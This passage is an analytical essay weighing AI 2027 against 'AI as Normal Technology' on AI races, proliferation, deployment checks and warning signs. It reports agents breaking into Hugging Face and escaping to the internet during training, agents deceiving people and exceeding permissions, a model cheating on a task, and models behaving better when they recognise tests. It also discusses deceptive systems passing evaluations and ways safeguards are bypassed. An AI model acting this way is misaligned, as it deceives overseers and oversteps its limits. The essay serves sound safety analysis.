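Starting at 10%, it would need 3.3 years. The scenario moves faster because governments waive rules in special zones, the AI converts existing factories, and trade with the human economy shortens the doubling time. Without that cooperation, an equally capable AI could take years longer to stop depending on people.

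### Races that regulators can stop

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety, as they did in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation. They argue that these races occur when companies can make other people bear the cost of accidents, and that regulation ends them by making the companies pay. They expect AI races to be confined to particular sectors, which governments can regulate separately.

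Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was also aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though it was still unclear how much these would eventually hurt the company. They think safety helped cause commercial success. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company, but the example shows that the most reckless competitor needn't win.

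They contrast this with social media, where regulators were slow to act and researchers still dispute how much harm the products cause. A car crash is much easier to trace to a manufacturer. They acknowledge that regulation might fail if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene, but they had not seen this happen in consequential tasks.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have less reason to compete by cutting safety, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. It gives the example of nuclear power, which didn't produce an arms race as nuclear weapons did. The paper allows that a government might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but it reports no sign of this. The rhetoric about racing China was about building models, and there was no matching rush to adopt them carelessly.

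This is a good argument about ordinary industries, but it leaves out much of what drives events in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. They also worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it. But in the scenario, fear of China determines whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 for research, and later whether commanders trust Agent-5. Their argument applies best to the factories and consumer products of 2028, which *AI 2027* places after the loss of control.

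Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting AI with consequential ones. Agent-5 would pass that test because it behaves well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. The scenario is partly consistent with this view, since probes detect Agent-4's scheming, but OpenBrain's leaders discount the evidence because it is ambiguous and a rival is close behind. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people would stop in that situation.

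### Pauses and releases in 2026

In 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

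In September, another agent used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company now trains them without internet access. It also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026).

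These decisions count against the idea that a leading company will never stop while it has rivals. The September pause resembles what OpenBrain's safety team wanted for Agent-4, but it was short. The two training pauses totaled 25 days, less than half of OpenBrain's two-month lead, so they don't show whether a company would stop long enough to lose first place. OpenAI could also respond by patching its software and cutting off internet access. A suspicion that a model has hidden goals is much harder to resolve, and waiting for proof could take far longer than 11 days.

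The same pauses would be a greater disadvantage in a closer race. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and describes a scenario in which two strong rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. Pausing for 25 days would use up most of that lead.

Competition continued after the cancelled release. About seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is also the first public model OpenAI rates "High" for its ability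 to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The company seems willing to hold back a model that behaves badly, but a "High" rating doesn't by itself prevent a release.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos is harder to interpret. Its staff began using the model on February 24, 2026, and four months later the company still hadn't released it to the public. Anthropic showed restraint in public deployment, but OpenBrain in AI 2027 also withholds Agent-2 from the public while using it to get ahead. The AI Futures Project opposes delaying public release unless the developer also slows its internal use.

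The US government has refused a general slowdown. In September, two days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any effort to "control and stifle" the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). That same week, Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* described a new US rule to limit Chinese access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

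This fits the scenario's president, who won't pause while he is ahead. But Trump's government had delayed Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6 earlier in the year, so it doesn't always favour speed. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent AI incidents, though they still had to discuss the details in November, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026). A government can also refuse to slow the development of AI without rushing to put it in charge of factories or weapons. The events of 2026 are stronger evidence of a race to build AI than of a race to hand over control.

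### If only the laboratory moves quickly

If OpenBrain built Agent-5 on schedule but officials, commanders and manufacturers hardly used it, its goals and its ability to hide them from the company would be unchanged. But it would have less political protection, because leaders who didn't depend on its advice would find it easier to order a shutdown. Agent-5 would have to rely on OpenBrain's managers, or escape and gain power illegally.

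The AI Futures Project accepts that an AI needs more capability to take over from inside a company than after public release, so the scenario is adoption-assisted. But research inside OpenBrain would continue, so the AI might soon become capable enough to take over from inside. In the story, the Agent-5 copies complete a century's worth of development in six months.

The group also doubts that people could keep a misaligned superhuman AI from public release for long. The AI might appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who oppose its release, or escape. Competition would also make it hard to give up such a useful system. These are reasons to expect access to spread, but access alone wouldn't build robots or convert factories. If only the military adopted AI quickly, the AI might have weapons but still need people.

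An AI that still depended on human workers would probably wait before killing everyone, as the AI in *AI 2027* does even after it has overwhelming power. Slow industrial adoption would therefore be more likely to delay extinction than to prevent it. People would have more years to shut the AI down, but somebody would have to persuade them to do it. In the story, the best evidence appears in autumn 2027, and the committee that sees it votes to continue.

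## Counting developers instead of users

When China steals the weights of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, the number of companies that can run the model rises from one to two, while the number of outside users stays close to zero. This is proliferation without adoption, and a scenario can depend on only one of them. In this table, "developers" means organisations that can build a dangerous model or run one independently.

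| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few users | One company trains a system like Sable, which takes over without needing customers | Dozens of organisations can build a dangerous model, and the least careful one loses control of it |
| Many users | Banks, hospitals and power companies rely on the same misaligned model, which turns on all of them at once | Production Web: automated companies using AI from many suppliers stop needing people |

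The two scenarios in the bottom row can't happen until a great many outsiders use AI. The one at the top right depends on the spread of something else, such as research knowledge, processors or stolen weights.

### The least careful builder

A capability-triggered scenario can occur if just one sufficiently capable system goes wrong. If only one company can build such a system, the outcome depends on how careful that company is, but if 30 companies can, one careless company may be enough to cause the scenario even when the other 29 are careful.

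Suppose that each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of catastrophically losing control of a misaligned model within some period, and that the developers' chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2%, an invented figure, the result is about 6% for three developers and about 45% for 30.

Real developers aren't equally careful, so who joins can matter more than how many join. If a fourth developer with a 20% chance of disaster joins three with a 2% chance each, the total rises from 6% to 25%. Adding eleven developers at 2% instead would raise it about as much.

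It also matters whether the newcomers build models or only run them. If a company publishes a model's weights and 1,000 organisations download them, all 1,000 start with the same trained model. Every copy has any bad goal that the original training produced, and downloading the model doesn't add new ones. But each organisation decides what the model may access and who monitors it, and some will train it further, which could give it new goals. So *n* is closer to the number of organisations that train models when estimating the goal link of the five-link test, but closer to the number that run them when estimating the chance that a misaligned model escapes.

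### Shared mistakes and shared defences

The formula treats developers' failures as independent, but developers use similar methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual way of training models has a hidden flaw. If it does, each developer has a 20% chance of disaster, and if it doesn't, the chance is zero. Each developer's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one disaster is now about 5% with three developers and 10% with 30.

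Shared methods therefore make the number of developers matter less, but they also make failures more likely to happen together. If the flaw exists and there are 30 developers, about six lose control, and the rest can't fully trust the AI they would use to help.

Developers appear to share some methods and faults. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Several of the laboratories dispute this. METR found that agents from four American companies routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks.

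There is weaker evidence that the same is true of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The security company Irregular told one of them, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, but that is a fault only if someone has told the model not to.

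The formula also assumes that nobody can contain a system once its developer loses control of it. Well-behaved AI might help by fixing the security holes that a rogue system would use, or by tracking down its copies. If it stopped nine in ten rogue systems, each developer's 2% risk would fall to 0.2%, and 30 developers would be about as dangerous as three without that defence.

| Assumption | 3 developers | 30 developers |
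|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 6% | 45% |
| One possible flaw in shared methods | 5% | 10% |
| Independent failures, nine in ten contained | 0.6% | 6% |

Nobody knows how much AI would help defenders in practice. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier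 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users receive the fix. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to their *Open-weight models*.

As with Sable, slow adoption could make this kind of scenario more dangerous, because hospitals and their software suppliers would have less AI to defend themselves with.

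### How long does a lead last?

The best-measured form of proliferation is the release of open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three months in its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better than it. The average gap rises to six months if the open model must have a higher estimated score than the closed model, rather than just a statistically close one.

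The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber capabilities separately in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. It also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

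More recent estimates differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and finds a longer lag than AISI's shortest figure. On general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3, no better open model had replaced it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

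| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The real lag is probably longer than the general figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep for themselves. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos for over a month before the company announced it in April, so an open model that matched it five months after the announcement was more than six months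 behind the best internal model.

Not everybody can run a downloadable model, also because the largest need expensive servers. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before. Organisations with good hardware might therefore be able to run a dangerous model within months of when it first appears, and hobbyists within about a year. Training a comparable model from scratch is harder, so the number of builders would probably grow more slowly.

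### Should governments try to keep the number small?

Nonproliferation policies limit how many organisations can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on processors, licences for building models, and bans on publishing weights. The basic case for them is that reducing *n* in the formula from 30 to three cuts the risk from 45% to 6%. Governments can also monitor a few companies more easily than hundreds.

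Nobody can recall published weights, either. AISI points out that the developer also loses the ability to monitor the model's use or ban users, and that anyone with the weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. These safeguards are meant to stop malicious users and wouldn't necessarily stop a model with its own bad goals, so losing the ability to monitor or withdraw the model matters more for misalignment than losing the safeguards.

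However, nonproliferation does little to reduce the risk from the leading company. Sable, Alex and Agent-4 all come from leading developers, and the leader will usually be the first to reach any capability threshold. A government that stopped everyone else from reaching it would still depend on that company to be careful.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is also infeasible to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. Enforcement would require unprecedented international coordination. Uren (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. By his reading, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies no longer think powerful cyber capabilities can be confined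 to benign actors, and he agrees.

This is a strong objection to keeping the number of developers small permanently, but a weaker one to buying time. The defenders who used Mythos first had about five months before a similarly skilled open model arrived. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting processors allegedly delayed Zhipu's releases, and that these rules and new obstacles to distillation could extend the lag of Chinese models to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November is a reason to doubt that projection. But even a few extra months would help if people used them to repair software or study the first dangerous model.

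Narayanan and Kapoor next object that concentration creates single points of failure. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is a good reason to want several suppliers, but the danger depends on adoption, because a flaw in a model that few organisations rely on can't do much damage. They expect adoption to be slow, so on their own view this harm from nonproliferation should also arrive slowly. They could reply that a policy adopted now might last for decades. Having more suppliers also provides less protection if they have all distilled the same model.

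They also argue that nonproliferation weakens resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. A country that relies on keeping AI scarce may be unprepared when somebody leaks the weights. It may neglect defences such as better software security, and only researchers at a few companies will have enough access to study the models closely. Advocates of nonproliferation can answer that governments can improve those defences while limiting access, and that selected defenders can get a model before the public does. But then somebody has to choose those defenders, whereas Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

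The two sides partly worry about different scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence and that promoting open models could make one harder to control. But they consider catastrophic misalignment much more speculative than harm from misuse or concentrated power, so they recommend cautiously promoting openness while preparing to change course. Someone who finds a capability-triggered takeover more plausible has reason to accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer chances of losing control.

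### Low adoption is the wrong evidence

The formula doesn't include the share of firms that use AI, so the fact that only a quarter of American firms use it isn't a reason to put off worrying about a careless laboratory losing control of a dangerous model. Thirty laboratories could each build such a model whether that share was 10%, 25% or 80%.

The two quantities also change at different speeds. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview became the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself in April 2026. By September, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model with strong abilities of the same kind. The Census Bureau's share of firms using AI rose by about three percentage points between late July and early October. Nobody could have inferred the change in hacking ability from that rise.

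Adoption affects *n* indirectly, because some companies could lose their funding if demand is weak, though a government laboratory or a thief doesn't need customers. Low adoption also weakens the defenders, so overall it could make this scenario more or less likely.

To judge a scenario of this kind, it is more useful to know how many organisations can train or run a model above the capability threshold, how soon others will be able to, and how well the least careful of them secures its systems. The open-model lag helps in estimating how soon others will be able to. Security is much harder to assess, because a laboratory with poor security has little reason to publish the details.

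## Whether checks at the point of deployment contain the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to nonproliferation is part of a broader argument that people can stop a misaligned system when they decide how far to rely on it. If organisations give AI important work only after it has done unimportant work well, slow adoption is itself a safety measure, because each stage gives them another chance to find faults.

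### The case for relying on adopters

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the order too literally, it may break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone considered letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that would turn the world into paperclips should first fail at a small task like this. They expect such failures to be caught early because organisations generally want evidence from small jobs before they trust a technology with large ones.

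Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, so companies will mostly want to control it without being told to. In their view, control doesn't require a person to approve every decision. That person would soon start approving decisions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as making a system's actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it passes a set limit. They also draw on newer ideas from AI safety research, such as having simpler, more reliable AI monitor more capable AI.

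Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want the main defences to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who wants to sell shoes from one who wants to steal passwords, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it. Similarly, suppliers can screen orders for the materials needed to make a biological weapon. The same defences would work against an AI with harmful goals of its own. This is probably the best part of their case, because the defences don't require anyone to find out what the AI wants. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

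Gradual adoption works as a filter only if a system's behaviour on minor tasks predicts its behaviour on major ones. The harm also has to come after the check, and the people who decide to deploy the system must stand to lose enough from its failure to take the check seriously.

### Does good behaviour in small jobs predict good behaviour in large ones?

A system can pass its early checks and then fail in use even without any deception. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The test data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool's predictions partly relied on the doctor's own conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example for a different purpose, to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly.

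Deceptive alignment is a more serious problem. A deceptively aligned system seems aligned until it has enough power to do harm, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. It would pass tests on minor tasks in order to be given major ones.

Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being sound, a 9% chance of being careless and a 1% chance of being deceptive. Sound systems never fail a minor task, and careless ones fail 1% of them. The table shows how those chances change after 1,000 tasks without a failure. All the inputs are invented.

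| | Before the tasks | After, if a deceptive system never slips | After, if it slips once in 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 98.9% | 99.85% |
| Careless | 9% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Deceptive | 1% | 1.1% | 0.15% |

A system that passes the tasks is almost certainly not careless. Passing also makes it slightly more likely that the system is a perfect deceiver, because perfect deceivers pass as often as sound systems. The tasks still work fairly well at filtering out deceivers that sometimes slip, so their value depends heavily on how well AI systems can tell when to behave.

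AI models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of a model recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. They also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested, so tests may make models look safer than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warned in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

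A model can recognise a test without having a hidden goal, and the 20.6% figure comes from a single run. Today's models also often fail to hide their deception. METR found plenty of it by agents inside AI companies, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests that included honesty. In that case, the check worked as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

A model's ability to recognize tests also matters less when the minor task is a real job, because a model that behaves well only in tests would misbehave there, and its employer might notice. But a deceptively aligned system only needs to tell small stakes from large ones, which is usually easy. For example, an agent that sorts invoices can see that it doesn't control the power grid.

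Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers have to keep working on after deployment. They acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they expect better AI to improve detection too.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because they give people time to find better solutions. It doubts that they will work against much more capable systems. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still worry that their employees might be spies. AI guards help only if they are on our side. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are supposed to defend their countries against each other but make a deal instead. The group accepts that defence might be possible if only some systems are misaligned.

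The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which members of both camps wrote together, says that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". It therefore recommends treating every system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. In particular, it opposes giving current AI autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

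If evaluations often miss misalignment, a clean record isn't enough to justify giving a system critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case then depends mostly on limiting what any system can do. *AI 2027* predicts that those limits will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and therefore treats alignment as extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but put more trust in other controls.

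### Harm that comes before the check

A model can cause harm while its developer is using or testing it internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. The harm happened during a safety evaluation, so the check itself created the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their thesis in the 2025 guide as the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. That is too simple unless "deployed" includes a developer's own use and testing.

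Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing had been normal for years. He thinks models are only now capable enough for a failed evaluation to affect real systems.

The attack doesn't show that a system could take over before release. The agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, as *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out, so OpenAI could still switch them off. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Still, the attack did harm before any customer could have rejected the model.

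Defences outside the model can still help at this stage, since they don't depend on anyone's decision to deploy it. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) suggests that Hugging Face turned to an open model because it probably lacked the special access that some American companies have to more capable ones. It also warns that newer models will attack software written by older ones, so defenders will need the most capable AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside defences, but it means those defences would be weaker if defenders were slow to adopt AI.

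Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI that improves itself would become superintelligent, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In the joint statement, they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. That danger would arise inside a developer, before other organisations could test the system.

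As of early September 2026, the selection of their own essays that Narayanan and Kapoor published on their newsletter included one arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but none about the summer's break-ins.

### Who pays when the check fails?

A company has a good reason to test its product if it pays for the failures. This incentive works better in transport than in social media, partly because crashes are easier to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor add that transport has had more than a century to develop its standards. In the car's early decades, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

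Medicine is more like transport, because doctors can lose lawsuits or have their licences revoked. The AI Futures Project cites heavy use of ChatGPT by doctors as evidence of rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Other uses included transcribing dictated notes. These doctors seem to be trying AI on safer tasks and keeping the decisions for themselves, as the argument predicts.

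Flattering chatbots are more like social media, because the company may profit before any harm appears. The GPT-4o update showed that a small trial doesn't filter out a fault that its participants like.

The AI Futures Project argues that some companies hardly check at all. It cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, which followed an update the group describes as untested. The developer briefly withdrew Grok, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that posting on a social network isn't a consequential task. But Grok's developer was one of the four companies with US Defense Department contracts, so an embarrassing public failure didn't rule it out for more serious work.

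Even a company that has to pay for its failures can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would gain $10 billion by deploying a system early, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so deploying early looks profitable. For a company worth $10 billion, the expected loss is only $100 million.

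Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would matter little if the company had already destroyed civilisation. They treat this mainly as a reason to prevent any company from becoming powerful enough to do so. That would help where the damage depends on having a huge number of customers, but less in a capability-triggered scenario, where a small company could do as much damage as a large one and would have less to lose.

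### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could establish whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, so the 2% reflected what astronomers didn't know about its path, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, a 10% estimate of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable future events are, so more observation is unlikely to settle it.

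The AI Futures Project considers this distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Learning an unknown fact, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change the estimate a great deal. The group compares dismissing speculative risks to doubting in early 2020 that the coronavirus would cause a pandemic, on the grounds that predicting one required unproven assumptions.

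The distinction is blurry but useful, though it isn't in itself a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 90% chance that misalignment poses no risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the risk is 50%. The overall risk is then 5%, and someone who has to act today should take it as seriously as any other 5% risk. Waiting makes sense if we can find out how large the risk is before the danger arrives. Astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid YR4, and observing it didn't bring it any closer. AI researchers, however, may have to build a more capable model to find out whether it is dangerous.

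The AI Futures Project is a little unfair when it interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as suggesting that policymakers shouldn't focus on speculative risks, since they support research, early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose drastic restrictions that could make other risks worse, and they set out the disadvantages again in a May 2026 essay, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces. According to Downes, who disagrees with the essay, one of its objections is that such restrictions tend to respond to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. The break-ins of 2026 are demonstrated harms, so this objection wouldn't apply to rules about how companies isolate the models they test. It would apply to a ban on building more capable models, although a demonstration of an irreversible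 takeover would come too late to prevent it.

### Where the argument holds

| Scenario | Does gradual adoption contain it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A careless or over-literal AI gets an important job | Yes, if failures are easy to trace and the deployer pays for them | It fails at minor jobs first |
| Gradual loss of control, as in the Production Web | In part | Adopters have years to check, but each system does its own job well and the harm comes from all of them together |
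| Influence-seeking AI exploits a crisis | In part | It passes the early checks, but limits on access can stop it from controlling too much |
| Escaped agents support themselves through crime | Only through outside defences | Nobody decides to deploy them, but banks and security teams can still stop them |
| One highly capable system takes over from inside its developer | No | The danger comes before outsiders decide anything, and outside defences may not hold against a system that capable |

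*AI 2027* fits the last row until senior officials begin to rely on Agent-5, whose good record gives them little reason to refuse its advice.

Developers could apply Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to their own use of AI. A company could give a new model minor research tasks before letting it monitor training runs, and limit its access to the computers that hold its weights. The joint statement recommends that independent auditors evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. Earlier checks would deal with much of the timing problem, but they would still be poor at detecting a model that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity. A company in a close race would also still be tempted to rush them.

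## Whether slow adoption hides the warning signs

Gradual adoption gives organisations time to check an AI system before they rely on it, but they also find its faults by using it. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, but users made it obvious within two days of the full rollout. If people discover faults mostly through use, slow adoption could leave them with fewer warnings before a dangerous system arrives.

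### Rare failures and many users

Suppose a model does something alarming once in every 10 million interactions, such as sending a customer's passwords to an outside server. This would happen about once every 100 days at 100,000 interactions a day, and about 100 times a day at a billion.

A clean record is also more reassuring when use is wide. If each interaction has the same chance *p* of failure, and the interactions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

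(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A company that tests a model in 10,000 conversations and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would still allow up to 300,000 failures a day.

| Interactions a day | Failures, at a rate of 1 in 10 million | Clean record needed to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
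| 100,000 | One every 100 days | 300 days |
| 10 million | One a day | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 100 a day | 43 minutes |

The table counts all failures, including those nobody notices. If users recognise and report only one failure in 1,000, the developer would hear of one about every ten days at a billion interactions a day, and about every 274 years at 100,000 a day.

The interactions also have to resemble the ones we are worried about. A billion chats about recipes and homework are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it ran a payments system for a month. People already chat with AI in enormous numbers, but few firms seem to let it make important decisions, so *n* is still small for delegated work. Slow adoption by firms mainly limits our evidence about this kind of use, which the Production Web and similar scenarios rely on.

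Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an older and broader version of this argument in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They prefer a slow takeoff partly because safety researchers would have time to see what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. But they are describing slow growth in capability, and concern spreads only if people can see that growth. If it happened over several years inside a few companies, the researchers there would learn a lot while everyone else had little reason to worry.

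### Warnings that never come, or don't help

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the chance of failure stays the same from one interaction to the next. That isn't true of a deceptively aligned system that is waiting for a good opportunity, so even a billion clean interactions don't limit the chance that it will fail in the first one that gives it real power.

Clarke and Martin discuss "warning shots", small or medium-sized accidents that show people that AI is unsafe. One of their examples is the factory in Christiano's story that colludes with its auditors. They point out that this accident happens only if the AI systems are fairly short-sighted. If the factory's AI and the auditors' AI realised that investigators would eventually catch them, they would wait, and there would be no false report to find.

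People can also respond to a real warning with the wrong fix. Clarke and Martin ask how far developers can correct misaligned AI by repairing one fault at a time, and they think the most dangerous case is the one where repairs work only until AI reaches a certain level of capability. Each success persuades people to trust AI with more, so they have handed over a great deal by the time the repairs stop working. If repairs always worked, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, accidents would keep happening and people would, with luck, slow down. Writing in 2021, Clarke and Martin saw a strong case that badly chosen training objectives would lead to the most dangerous case unless training methods improved. Wide use would then produce more warnings, but also more successful repairs and more misplaced confidence.

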